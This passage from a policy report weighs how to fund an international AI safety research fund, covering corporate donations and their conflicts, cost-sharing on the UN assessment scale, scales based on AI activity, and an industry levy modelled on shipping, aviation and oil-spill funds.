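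Advisers, like companies, can have conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, sits on the Project's advisory board, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won one of the 60 grants. Because the field is small, a fund that excluded everyone connected to an adviser would lose many of its best applicants. The application guidance describes a final panel independent of the research sponsors but contains no rule on advisers' organisations. A larger fund should publish a rule on how it handles applications from them.

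### Computing time and model credits

Companies offer much of their support in kind. The Alignment Project began with £5 million of cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). If the project's final £27 million includes those credits, they make up about 19 per cent of it, slightly more than the roughly 17 per cent that the example fund could use as computing.

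Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has promised British researchers far more, with $50 million worth of computing a year for five years through British cloud companies, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. The computing is for research on the safety and security of AI agents. At the notional $2 an hour used earlier, each year's gift would buy 25 million hours, enough to run about 2,850 processors continuously.

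One year of this computing is worth more on paper than the whole Alignment Project, which raised about $36 million. But if salaries make up five sixths of a project's cost, as assumed earlier, researchers would need $250 million a year in salaries to use it all. Nvidia's announcement includes no money for salaries. Unless a research council or another donor pays for staff, much of the computing will go to groups that already have them.

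Nvidia's pledge also names some of its beneficiaries: the Oxford-led BOLD lab, the SOFAIR project led by University College London, and Imperial College London. All three may deserve the support, but naming recipients is the tightest kind of earmark, and it bypasses the open competition that makes the Alignment Project's choices easy to defend. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the findings. It earns most of its money from selling chips for large AI systems, and would lose sales if research led governments to limit the size of those systems.

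OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar offers to a planned British laboratory for AI and biosecurity. The government is putting in £100 million. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to some of its models, and Anthropic will add up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The two companies could account for two thirds of the laboratory's stated resources without giving any cash.

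Credits of this kind are harder to value than computing time. The fund can compare several suppliers' prices for an hour on a standard chip, but only OpenAI sets the price of OpenAI's models. A fund that accepted such credits should record what it received, such as a number of queries, and leave the credits out of any calculation of who has paid how much. They could still be very useful, because a researcher can't study a model without access to it.

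### Safeguards on company gifts

A fund could start by pooling gifts blindly. The trustee mixes all company money in one account, accepts no conditions on its use, and never tells researchers or donors which gift paid for which grant. A donor such as OpenAI then couldn't claim credit for a flattering study or complain about paying for a critical one. Blind pooling can only reduce the pressure on researchers, because they would still see the list of donors and know if one company had paid for a fifth of the programme.

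A limit on each company's share of the fund, like the limit on the American share at the Global Fund, would address the size of company gifts. Under a 20 per cent limit, OpenAI could have given the Alignment Project £5.35 million, a quarter of the £21.4 million from other funders. It gave £5.6 million, so the Project would have had to decline £250,000 or find another £1 million elsewhere.

The fund also needs a limit on total company contributions. Without one, five companies could each give 20 per cent and pay for everything. Even excluding Anthropic and Microsoft, OpenAI's cash and Amazon's credits would together come to £10.6 million, or 39 per cent of the Project's total if that total includes the credits. A joint limit of one third would cap company contributions at 50 cents for every dollar from governments and philanthropists.

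Selection should be separate from fundraising. Company staff would not score proposals, read rejected ones or see results before publication. The Alignment Project's independent panel is a good start, but letting each funder apply its own criteria undoes part of the benefit. The fund could still ask company researchers for technical advice, as long as they did not advise on work about their employer or its competitors.

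Two further conditions would place little burden on companies. They could pay the whole gift in advance, so that nobody could withhold money after an unwelcome finding. They could also promise in writing that researchers would have the same access to their models whatever earlier studies had found. This promise would be hard to enforce, since a company can always refuse access by citing security or a shortage of capacity, but the refusal would at least be public.

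### Is such money better than none?

The practical case for taking company money is strong. The Alignment Project went from launch to 60 grants in under seven months, while governments were still signing declarations without budgets. American companies and philanthropists gave to this British scheme even though the American government has not joined it, so a fund can raise voluntary money in countries whose governments may not pay dues. OpenAI also rightly argues that independent teams can pursue ideas that don't suit any company's plans, such as mathematical work that would matter only if today's methods fail.

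A researcher also benefits from a three-year grant whoever pays for it. Refusing company money would have cost the Project at least a fifth of its budget, and only a compulsory levy could have made the companies spend that money on outside research instead.

The sums are still small. The Alignment Project's entire £27 million would cover about four months of the example fund's $100 million annual budget, and its donors have not yet agreed to contribute again.

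Gifts from companies may also lead governments to give less. There is little evidence of this in AI safety, and Britain gave its own institute more money after the companies joined. But a finance minister looking for savings would surely notice that OpenAI had offered to pay. The joint limit of one third would also help discourage such cuts. If governments cut their contributions by $10 million, the fund would have to turn away up to $5 million of company money, and ministers would have to explain a total loss of up to $15 million.

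## Sharing costs by national income

Assessed dues and replenishments in which governments agree on a total and then split it both need a scale that sets each country's share. Most international bodies start from national income, on the principle that members should contribute according to their capacity to pay.

Other principles would divide the costs differently. If members paid according to benefit, a country that relied heavily on AI in its banks and hospitals would owe more than one that barely used it. If they paid according to the risk they caused, as polluters pay for a clean-up, most of the cost would fall on the countries where companies build the most powerful systems. The benefit of research that anyone can use is hard to measure, but it probably rises with national income because rich countries have more to lose when systems fail. Charging by risk would instead favour a scale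 based on AI activity.

The UN bases contributions to its peacekeeping budget on both national income and responsibility. The five permanent members of the Security Council pay more than their regular share because they have a special responsibility for international security, and the extra money covers discounts for poorer states. In 2025 this surcharge raised China's rate from 20.0 to 23.8 per cent, according to UN figures.

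### How the UN works out its scale

The UN has used the same method for its regular budget since 2001. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024), an account by the expert committee that prepares the scale, the calculation has six steps:

1. Statisticians take each member's gross national income (GNI), which is everything its residents and companies earn at home and abroad. They convert it to dollars, normally at market exchange rates, and work out each member's share of the world total. They run the whole calculation twice, with average incomes for 2020–22 and for 2017–22, and take the midpoint of the two results.
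2. For countries below the World Bank's high-income line, they subtract an eighth of the country's foreign debt from its yearly income, on the assumption that debts take eight years to repay. The actual average is now about nine and a half years.
3. Countries with a below-average income per head get a discount. If a country's income per head is *y* and the world average is *T*, its share falls by 0.8 × (1 − *y*/*T*). A country at half the world average gets 40 per cent off, and one at a tenth of it gets 72 per cent off. Members above the average pay for these discounts, except the United States, which the ceiling protects.
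4. Every member pays at least 0.001 per cent, the floor. In 2024 that came to $31,509.
5. No country on the UN's list of least developed countries pays more than 0.01 per cent. Bangladesh has 0.46 per cent of world income and would otherwise owe about 0.17 per cent.
6. No member pays more than 22 per cent. The others take on whatever this ceiling removes, in proportion to their shares, apart from members at the floor or at the limit for the least developed countries.

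The table follows four members through the calculation for 2025–27.

| Share of the UN budget, in per cent | United States | China | Japan | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world income | 24.976 | 18.448 | 5.500 | 0.111 |
| After the debt adjustment | 25.283 | 18.354 | 5.568 | 0.107 |
| After the low-income discount | 25.283 | 19.319 | 6.595 | 0.035 |
| After the floor and the limit for the least developed | 25.283 | 19.374 | 6.614 | 0.035 |
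| After the 22 per cent ceiling | 22.000 | 20.004 | 6.930 | 0.037 |

Kenya's share of the costs is a third of its share of world income. Japan and most other rich members pay 26 per cent more than their share of world income, and the United States pays 12 per cent less.

The General Assembly adopted this scale on 24 December 2024 by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses*, 2024). It also asked the committee for advice on the method in time for the session that opens in September 2027, when members should settle the scale for 2028–30. The committee has not yet proposed a new method. At its June 2025 session, it put off every element for further study (United Nations, *Committee on Contributions*).

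### Who pays for the ceiling

The UN has always capped the share of its regular budget that any one member pays. The cap was 39.89 per cent in 1946, fell in stages to 25 per cent by 1974, and has been 22 per cent since 2001. The United States is the only member whose share it reduces.

The ceiling lowers the American share by 3.28 percentage points, or about $110 million a year on the 2026 budget. China covers about $21 million of that and Japan about $10 million. Even Kenya pays slightly more, as the last row of the table shows.

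The United States actually saves more than this, because the ceiling also exempts it from sharing the cost of the low-income discount. Without a ceiling, it would owe roughly 28 per cent. The amount that the ceiling shifts to other members changes with the American share of world income. It was 8.5 points in 2007–09 and less than one point in 2016–18, and is 3.3 points now.

### China's rise

China's share rose from 15.3 per cent in 2022–24 to 20.0 per cent, which costs it about $160 million more a year. Its share of world income rose by only 1.8 points, so economic growth accounts for well under half of the 4.75-point increase.

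Most of the rest comes from the low-income discount. In the three-year calculation, China's income per head passed the world average, so China lost its discount and began paying for other countries' discounts. In the six-year calculation, it was just below the average. Across the two calculations, China's income per head was $11,683 and the world average was $11,685. A small change in the yuan's exchange rate could therefore put China above or below the average in the next scale, and change its bill by far more than its economy had changed.

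Japan's share fell by 14 per cent, France's by 11 per cent, and Britain's and South Korea's by 9 per cent each, partly because China now helps to pay for the discounts and partly because these countries' shares of world income had shrunk. The United States' share stayed at 22 per cent.

The committee has discussed ways to smooth the jump in a member's share when its income passes the average. For example, every member, including those just below the average, could share the cost of the discounts, as they did before 1979. Some committee members objected that rising shares reflect real growth. A safety fund with China as its second-largest payer would benefit from a smoothing rule from the start, because a jump of several million dollars would be an excuse to pay late or leave.

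### The example fund's bill

The eleven members of the example fund together pay 69.923 per cent of the UN's regular budget. To raise the full $100 million from them, the fund divides each state's UN percentage by 0.69923. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2025) likewise adapts the UN scale to its own members, which do not include the United States.

The convention also keeps a 22 per cent ceiling. On the current scale, China's share without the United States would rise to 25.6 per cent, so the ceiling would now lower China's share. The last column of the table shows the example fund with a 22 per cent ceiling.

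| State | UN scale, 2025–27 | Bill, rescaled | Bill, rescaled with a 22% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $31.5m | $22.0m |
| China | 20.004% | $28.6m | $22.0m |
| Japan | 6.930% | $9.9m | $13.9m |
| Germany | 5.692% | $8.1m | $11.4m |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | $5.7m | $8.0m |
| France | 3.858% | $5.5m | $7.7m |
| Canada | 2.543% | $3.6m | $5.1m |
| South Korea | 2.349% | $3.4m | $4.7m |
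| Australia | 2.040% | $2.9m | $4.1m |
| Singapore | 0.479% | $0.7m | $1.0m |
| Kenya | 0.037% | $0.05m | $0.07m |
| Total | 69.923% | $100m | $100m |

These are small sums for any of the eleven governments. The rescaled contributions come to about 9 cents a year per American, 11 cents per Singaporean and 2 cents per person in China. Kenya would pay about $53,000, less than a tenth of an average Alignment Project grant.

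Rescaling raises the American share well above 22 per cent, so the United States would pay the $22 million used in earlier examples only if the fund kept the UN's 22 per cent ceiling. Because the fund has only eleven members, that ceiling would cost the others much more than it does at the UN. It would limit the shares of the two largest payers, and the other nine would pay $56 million in total instead of $40 million. A 30 per cent ceiling would limit only the American share and raise every other member's contribution by about 2 per cent.

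### Plain income and purchasing power

The founders might prefer a simpler measure than the UN's. The next table divides the same $100 million in three other ways. The first column uses the UN's own income figures for 2017–22, without the debt adjustment, the discount or the ceiling. The other two columns use the International Monetary Fund's April 2025 estimates of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what each economy produces, for 2025. The last column converts GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries.

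| State | Income, 2017–22 | GDP, 2025 | GDP at purchasing power, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $38.0m | $42.3m | $29.8m |
| China | $28.1m | $26.6m | $39.7m |
| Japan | $8.4m | $5.8m | $6.6m |
| Germany | $6.9m | $6.6m | $6.0m |
| United Kingdom | $4.8m | $5.3m | $4.3m |
| France | $4.7m | $4.4m | $4.4m |
| Canada | $3.1m | $3.1m | $2.7m |
| South Korea | $2.8m | $2.5m | $3.3m |
| Australia | $2.5m | $2.5m | $1.9m |
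| Singapore | $0.6m | $0.8m | $0.9m |
| Kenya | $0.17m | $0.18m | $0.39m |

If shares were based on national income alone, without the UN's adjustments, the United States would pay $38.0 million instead of $31.5 million. Every other rich member would pay less, and Kenya would pay about three times as much. Rescaling the UN percentages does not fully remove the effect of the ceiling, because the 22 per cent US share is already capped.

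The changes from switching to 2025 GDP mainly reflect exchange rates. The yen has weakened sharply since 2017–22, so Japan's bill falls by almost a third. GDP also differs slightly from national income because it leaves out what Japanese investors earn abroad and includes the profits that foreign companies make in Singapore and send home.

Adjusting for purchasing power changes countries' shares the most. A haircut or a flat costs less in China than in the United States, so a dollar buys more there. After this adjustment, China's economy is a third larger than America's, and China becomes the largest payer. Kenya's bill more than doubles, to over seven times what it would pay on the UN scale.

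Market exchange rates suit a fund that bills its members in dollars, because China has to pay those bills with yuan at the market rate. Purchasing-power rates would be fairer if members mostly paid for researchers at home, since a Chinese or Kenyan salary costs less in dollars. The International Monetary Fund blends the two in its formula for members' financial contributions. For the example fund, any blend would start an argument with China that the UN's market-rate method avoids.

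### The case for an income scale

The UN scale's main advantage is that governments have already agreed to it, so the fund would not have to negotiate its own. The fund would also get an updated scale every three years at no cost. Research ministries are already familiar with income formulas, because CERN, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and ESA's compulsory programmes all charge their members by national income. A finance minister could check a contribution, such as Canada's $3.6 million, against the UN scale.

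Not every country supports the scale. In December 2024, Russia unexpectedly forced a vote on it in the General Assembly's budget committee, which approved it by 151 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Russia, Belarus, Comoros, Nicaragua and Sudan voted against. The dispute seems to have been at least partly about territory. Earlier that year, one member of the expert committee had wanted the scale to count the island of Mayotte's income with Comoros instead of France, and to use a Russian census that includes Crimea. The other members refused.

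An income scale is also hard to manipulate. The UN publishes each member's share at each step of the calculation, so outsiders can check the method. To cut its dues, a government would have to understate its national income, which would probably alarm investors and cost it far more than it saved.

Exchange rates are the main weakness of the UN scale. In 2024 Iran sent a deputy foreign minister to ask the committee for a more favourable rate. The committee agreed that the market rate distorted Iran's income but chose a different replacement from the one Iran wanted. It also used adjusted rates for Lebanon and Venezuela and rejected a request from Libya. Some income data are also missing, so UN statisticians had to estimate the 2022 income of 36 of the 193 members. An experienced committee can handle these problems, and a new fund that adopted the UN scale would get the committee's work for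 free.

Finally, the scale lowers what poor members pay. The low-income discount gives Kenya a seat and a vote for the price of a junior researcher's salary, and the fund can add other poor countries on the same terms. Some rich members on the committee complained that about a third of the discount goes to upper-middle-income countries, as does most of the debt relief, including to countries that make large foreign loans themselves. These complaints matter little for the example fund, where Kenya is the only poor member, but they would matter if the fund later admitted Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico.

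### The objections

An income scale does not account for the size of a country's AI industry. Germany would pay 43 per cent more than Britain, although Britain has the larger AI industry by most measures. A German minister could see this as subsidising research on risks that come mainly from other countries.

The usual reply is that Germany needs the research as much as Britain does, because a dangerous model can cause harm far from where it was built. Contributing to a public good is also different from paying compensation. The objection matters little in practice for the largest members, since the United States and China would already pay 60 per cent of the rescaled budget. It is stronger among the middle-sized members, but a surcharge like the one for peacekeeping could address it without replacing the income scale.

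The UN scale also responds slowly to growth. Bills for 2027 are based on national incomes from 2017 to 2022, or about 2020 on average, before the current AI boom began. If AI made one country much richer, its share would take years to catch up.

The delay currently favours the United States, which would pay $38.0 million based on the older income figures and $42.3 million based on 2025 GDP. Japan loses most, and its government could reasonably complain that its contribution is calculated from a time when the yen was stronger.

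Since 1997, the UN committee has considered recalculating the scale annually. Many of its members think bills would become less predictable and national budgets harder to plan, and the General Assembly would have to approve a new scale each year. Both problems would be smaller for a $100 million fund, where even the $2.6 million difference between the two sets of figures for Japan would hardly affect its national budget. The founders could recalculate shares yearly from the latest three years of data, but they would lose the advantage of using a scale that someone else maintains.

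The last objection is that the ceiling helps the richest member at everyone else's expense. Some members of the expert committee have proposed limiting the other countries' payments too, to no more than 20 or 30 per cent above their shares of world income. Opponents replied that this would undo part of the relief for poorer countries. China's delegate told a UN committee in 2024 that the scale should fully reflect each country's capacity to pay, according to a United Nations meeting record. China now covers more of the shortfall from the American ceiling than any other member.

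A ceiling can still be worth its cost, because it limits how much the fund depends on one government. If the United States stopped paying, the fund would lose 22 per cent of its income with the UN's ceiling and 31.5 per cent without it. Congress, which already caps US payments for UN peacekeeping, might also approve a smaller contribution more readily. But a 22 per cent ceiling would cost the other nine members $16 million a year and cut China's bill by $6.6 million, which China has not requested. A 30 per cent ceiling would cost the other members less but protect the fund less. The founders could agree to lower it as more countries joined and the extra cost for each fell.

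## Sharing costs by AI industry or computing power

An AI-activity scale would divide the fund's costs by each country's share of AI investment, revenue, computing power or model training. It would address the complaint that Germany would pay more than Britain under an income scale despite having a smaller AI industry. International bodies for shipping, aviation, oil spills and satellites have all based charges on industry size. Their formulas suggest that the choice of measure matters at least as much as the decision to charge by industry size.

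### Who creates the risk, and who profits

One argument for such a scale is that those who create a risk should pay for it, as polluters do. The principle works well for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, but the risk from computing time depends on how it is used. Meta and Google use many of their AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend content, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the developers of the most advanced models. A country could therefore have many chips but create little of the risk that the fund would study.

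The size of an AI industry or its computing power also doesn't measure how careful its developers are. A developer that tests its models thoroughly creates less risk than a careless one with the same number of chips. And if a developer in China publishes a model that anyone can download, someone in Canada could misuse it.

A fund of $100 million a year is too small to discourage AI companies from training large models, and discouraging harm is the other purpose of making polluters pay. World AI computing capacity equals about 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, a standard unit, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The fund's whole budget would come to less than $6 a year per chip. Renting one H100 for a year costs about $17,500 at the notional $2 an hour used earlier, so nobody would train a smaller model to avoid the charge. The polluter argument therefore has to rest on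 fairness alone.

The other argument is that those who profit from AI should pay for making it safe. Investment is the easiest thing to measure, but it is not the same as profit, and many investors may lose their money. Much of the gain also goes to customers abroad. Stanford HAI describes the evidence that AI raises productivity across whole economies as early and mixed. Any profits that a country's residents and companies make count towards its national income, so an income scale also charges for them, after a delay.

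Both arguments equate a state with its companies. If the United States paid more because OpenAI and Google are based there, American taxpayers would bear the cost unless the government recovered it from the companies.

The argument for charging countries by the risk their AI industries create is stronger when it rests on their governments' power to reduce that risk. The American government can order American developers to test their models, a power the German government lacks. The UN's peacekeeping surcharge rests on similar reasoning, which better supports adding a modest surcharge to the income scale than replacing the scale.

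### How shipping and aviation divide their costs

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, charges its members mainly by the size of their registered fleets. IMO's *Resolution A.726(17)* (1991) divided the dues into three parts. Members shared about 3 per cent equally. Another 10 to 12 per cent (the wording is ambiguous) depended on each member's band on the UN scale. The rest, at least 85 per cent, depended on tonnage, with one unit for every 1,000 tons above the first 50,000. In late 2025 the dues still depended on a member's economic weight and fleet, according to Lloyd's List's *The cheque's in the post*.

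Shipowners can choose where to register, and many choose countries with low fees. Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Malta, the Bahamas, Greece and Japan together had about 58 per cent of the world fleet by carrying capacity under their flags in January 2025 (Shipping Australia, 2025). If the weights are still close to those of 1991, these seven states owe roughly half of the £38.1 million that IMO is charging its members for 2026. Bill Hemmings, of the campaign group Transport & Environment, complained in *And we want the IMO to solve climate change?* that the six largest flag states had more than half of world tonnage but only 0.5 per cent of world GDP.

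Small flag states can afford these bills because they collect registration fees from shipowners. The formula raises money reliably enough, but it doesn't charge the countries that own most of the ships or depend most on trade. A scale that counted data centres by location could have the same problem, with Malaysia paying for machines owned by American companies.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, gives industry a much smaller weight. National income, adjusted for income per head, makes up 75 per cent of its formula, and each country's share of the carrying capacity of scheduled flights makes up the other 25 per cent. International flights count three times as much as domestic ones. No member pays less than 0.06 per cent or, in principle, more than 25 per cent. Only those two limits have changed since the method was adopted in 1959, according to ICAO's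 draft scale for 2026–28, *Проект шкалы взносов на 2026, 2027 и 2028 годы* (2025). A council working group reviewed the method after 2010 and recommended no changes.

The aviation component changes some countries' shares substantially. Singapore pays 0.48 per cent at the UN but would pay 0.95 per cent under the draft. The United Arab Emirates, home to two large airlines, would pay 1.95 per cent, more than Australia or Spain. China would pay 16.55 per cent, compared with 20.0 per cent at the UN, and the United States would pay 21.69 per cent, almost the same as at the UN.

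The example fund could also copy how ICAO handles new members. If a state joins between scales, ICAO adds that state's dues to the existing 100 per cent, so the organisation has more money to spend until the next scale takes effect. The fund would then not need a separate vote to raise its budget each time it grew.

### What to count

A country's AI industry can be measured by private investment, revenue, computing power or model training, and the results differ. The table compares the United States and China on three measures that have recent figures and on the UN scale.

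| Measure | United States | China | American figure divided by Chinese figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale, 2025–27 | 22.0% | 20.0% | 1.1 |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Computing power, by location of the machines | 77.6% | 10.8% | 7.2 |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 23 |

The investment figures come from Stanford HAI's report, as cited in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. CIW adds that Chinese state guidance funds, which put public money into companies, complicate the comparison. Private investment also leaves out much of what established companies spend on data centres, one of the industry's largest costs. A contribution scale based on private investment would undercharge China and count only part of the American industry.

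Revenue would be a better guide to ability to pay. But large technology companies combine AI revenue with advertising, search and cloud revenue in their accounts, and they can record a sale in a country other than the customer's. Members would first have to agree on what counts as AI revenue, and companies would have to report it separately.

Counts of notable models have the advantage of being public. Epoch AI chooses the models for Stanford HAI's count by hand, using criteria such as technical advances, historical importance and citations. A small model can count as much as one that cost a thousand times more to train. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, yet the count includes only one British model for 2025.

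Training computation is a closer measure of the risk, because the most capable models generally need the most of it. Poleg's charts of Epoch AI's model database show that the United States and China account for nearly all the training computation of frontier models. A scale based on training computation would charge the other nine members of the example fund almost nothing.

### Three ways to count computing power

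If an American cloud company runs a data centre in Japan and rents it to a French developer, the same chips count towards Japan's total if computing power is assigned by location, the United States' if by owner, and France's if by the developer's home country.

| Way of counting | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the machines | 77.6% | 10.8% |
| Nationality of the owner | at least 71% | about 11% |
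| Developer's home country, training only | nearly all, together with China | nearly all, together with the United States |

The location figures come from Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which maps 482 computing clusters from Epoch AI's data but leaves out many others. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The full American share must be higher, because other American companies own chips too. The Chinese ownership figure, from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, measures electrical power. Chinese chips generally do less work per watt, so China's share of computing performance is probably lower.

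Older figures still circulate. In April 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues put the United States at about 75 per cent and China at 15 per cent of a set of roughly 500 AI supercomputers. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a graphic from the bank MUFG, gives the same two percentages as estimates for 2025–26. A fund that billed governments by their share of computing power would need to know when the underlying data were collected.

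Counting computing power by location instead of by owner makes little difference to the two largest shares. It probably matters more for countries such as Japan, Germany and Australia, where American companies run large data centres. Counting by developer would make a bigger difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use, and Epoch AI credits those chips to the cloud companies that own them.

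Forecasts for China also differ. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share will rise to about 15 per cent by 2031. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. If the second forecast is more accurate, China's contribution would fall while its economy grew.

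### The example fund on two measures

Of these measures, only computing power by location and notable models have enough figures to charge all eleven members. Countries other than the United States and China together have 11.6 per cent of computing power. The table assigns all of it to the fund's other nine members, in proportion to their UN scale payments. This overstates their shares, because countries outside the fund, such as India and the United Arab Emirates, also have chips. The blends weight the UN-based bill at 75 per cent and the AI measure at 25 per cent.

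| State | Income: UN scale, rescaled | Computing power by location | Notable models, 2025 | 75/25 blend with computing power | 75/25 blend with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $31.5m | $77.6m | $56.8m | $43.0m | $37.8m |
| China | $28.6m | $10.8m | $34.1m | $24.2m | $30.0m |
| Japan | $9.9m | $2.9m | $0 | $8.2m | $7.4m |
| Germany | $8.1m | $2.4m | $0 | $6.7m | $6.1m |
| United Kingdom | $5.7m | $1.7m | $1.1m | $4.7m | $4.6m |
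| France | $5.5m | $1.6m | $1.1m | $4.5m | $4.4m |
| Canada | $3.6m | $1.1m | $1.1m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| South Korea | $3.4m | $1.0m | $5.7m | $2.8m | $3.9m |
| Australia | $2.9m | $0.8m | $0 | $2.4m | $2.2m |
| Singapore | $0.7m | $0.2m | $0 | $0.6m | $0.5m |
| Kenya | $0.05m | $0.02m | $0 | $0.04m | $0.04m |

Stanford HAI's chart lists only selected countries, so some countries shown with zero models may have produced one or two. The table also leaves out Hong Kong's single model, which the chart lists separately from China's.

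Sharing costs by computing power alone would more than double the American bill and cut China's by almost two thirds. If the other nine members have only half of the remaining computing power, the American bill would rise to about $82 million. Every member except the United States would save money, so ten of the eleven would have a selfish reason to vote for this scale, while the United States would have good reason to stay out.

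If members shared costs according to how many notable AI models each had produced, China would pay more than under an income scale. But five members would pay nothing for the research, including Japan and Germany, the third and fourth largest economies in the group.

The blended formulas are more plausible. Giving computing power a 25 per cent weight adds $11.5 million to the American bill and cuts China's by $4.5 million. The difference between Germany and Britain falls from $2.4 million to $2 million, but the German complaint remains, partly because the table has no separate computing figures for the two countries and splits the remainder by income. With models in place of computing power, the difference is $1.5 million.

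Even the milder blend with models would charge the United States a larger share than any legal or agreed limit it has insisted on elsewhere: 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, 25 per cent for peacekeeping and 33 per cent at the Global Fund. An AI component therefore makes an American contribution fairer on one view of responsibility but less likely to get through Congress.

A ceiling would cancel most of the AI component's effect. Under ICAO's 25 per cent limit, the United States and China would each pay $25 million whether the fund used the income scale or either blend. The AI component would then change only how the other nine divide the remaining $50 million, where the amounts are small and the data are weakest. A ceiling of 40 per cent would leave most of the AI component in place, but it would make the fund very dependent on the United States.

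That dependence is the most serious drawback of charging by AI activity. If the United States stopped paying, the other members would pay $68.5 million on the income scale, just enough to cover the $66.7 million due each year on earlier grants. On the scale blended with computing power, they would pay $57 million, leaving the fund almost $10 million short before it signed any new grants. On computing power alone, they would pay $22.4 million.

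### Secrecy, gaming and sudden swings

A government can refuse to pay a bill it considers wrong, so the data behind the scale must be hard to dispute. Shipping has registers and aviation has flight schedules, but AI has to rely on estimates. Several of the largest American developers no longer publish how big their models are or how long they trained them. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code. When developers do not report training computation, Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the model's design and training data. When it can do neither, it may infer the figure from the model's test scores. Test scores are a reasonable basis for a research estimate, but a finance ministry would not accept an invoice based on them.

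Ownership data have similar gaps. Epoch AI publishes ranges for many of its estimates and puts a significant minority of the world's chips in an "Other" category. Its figures for China exclude smuggled chips, though in September 2026 it reported trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. China would have little reason to declare chips that American export controls forbid it to buy, and the United States would have good reason to claim that China had many of them.

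Moving data centres to escape the charge is less of a worry, because the saving of $6 a year for each H100-equivalent would never cover the cost of the move. The oil pollution funds prevent similar avoidance by counting oil that a tanker lands in a non-member state if it then travels overland to a member. An AI scale could count rented foreign computing power in the same way, if cloud companies disclosed their customers. Governments could cheat more cheaply by under-reporting, since each member would supply the figures used to calculate its own bill.

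If costs were shared by the number of notable models, each one would add about $1.1 million to its country's bill on a pure scale and $284,000 on the blend. No company would delay a release for that, but a ministry that had to pay might be less keen to support public research models. The research arm of the electronics group LG made four of South Korea's five notable models in 2025. On the pure scale, those four would account for $4.5 million of the country's $5.7 million bill.

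AI data also change much faster than national income. American private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in 2024, about 12 times China's and 24 times Britain's, according to The CC Press' *U.S. AI investment hits $109.1B in 2024 amid policy shifts*. A year later it was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's. If the United States and China had divided their combined $60.1 million contribution under the income scale in proportion to investment, China's share would have dropped from $4.6 million to $2.5 million in a year.

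Stanford HAI estimates that computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. A country's share would fall by 70 per cent within a year if it neither added nor lost any chips, and could jump if it opened one very large data centre.

Giving the industry measure only a quarter of the weight does not prevent such swings at ICAO. South Korea's share was 2.21 per cent for 2020–22, 3.16 per cent for 2023–25 and 2.30 per cent in the draft for 2026–28. The pandemic probably caused much of this, because some countries' airlines kept flying cargo while others' stood idle. For 2008 ICAO limited any increase in a member's share to 20 per cent of the previous year's share, but it has set no such limit since. The example fund could average its AI data over three years and permanently limit increases. Because computing power is growing so quickly, however, an average would always describe an earlier stage of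 the industry, a fault critics also find in the UN scale.

### Charging the companies

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a levy on leading AI companies of about 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The money would go into a common fund, which would choose and pay the independent assessors who test the companies' models. Koivula, a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and Tlaie, of the safety group SaferAI, expect the levy to raise $10 million to $50 million from each company.

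Because the rate is fixed, the fund would grow with the industry. Epoch AI says that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. At that level, a rate of 0.05 per cent would raise $500 million, and the example fund would need only 0.01 per cent. But the plan depends on the companies' consent. Koivula and Tlaie hoped that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, would provide the first money. For independent management, they pointed to the Meridian Institute's work with the AI Safety Fund, but Meridian had announced a month earlier that it was closing.

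The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds, which compensate victims of oil spills from tankers, charge a compulsory levy on any company or other body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a member state in a year. Each state reports who received the oil and how much. The members' assembly decides how much money to raise and divides this by the total tonnage to get a price per tonne. The Funds then invoice the recipients directly. A state owes the money only if it has volunteered to pay.

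In November 2025 the assembly set a levy of £8 million for general costs on the 1.445 billion tonnes of oil received in 2024, or just over half a penny per tonne, according to IOPC Funds (2025). It set three more levies for particular spills, bringing the total to £34.5 million. A refinery that had received 10 million tonnes in each of the years concerned would owe about £236,000 in all. The assembly sets the levy for general costs according to need, so it has varied from nothing in 2020 to £12.2 million in 2021, and a steadier total would suit a research fund better.

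The system depends on honest reports, and some are missing. The funds' tonnage figures include estimates, and the assembly's November 2025 meetings reviewed whether members were filing their oil reports, according to ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* (2025).

An AI levy could charge the owners of chips above some threshold. There are relatively few large owners, and five companies own 71 per cent of the world's computing capacity. The owners could pass the charge on to developers through cloud prices, so a French developer using a Japanese data centre would pay its share without filing any forms. A company that disliked a study could stop making voluntary donations, but it could not legally withhold the levy.

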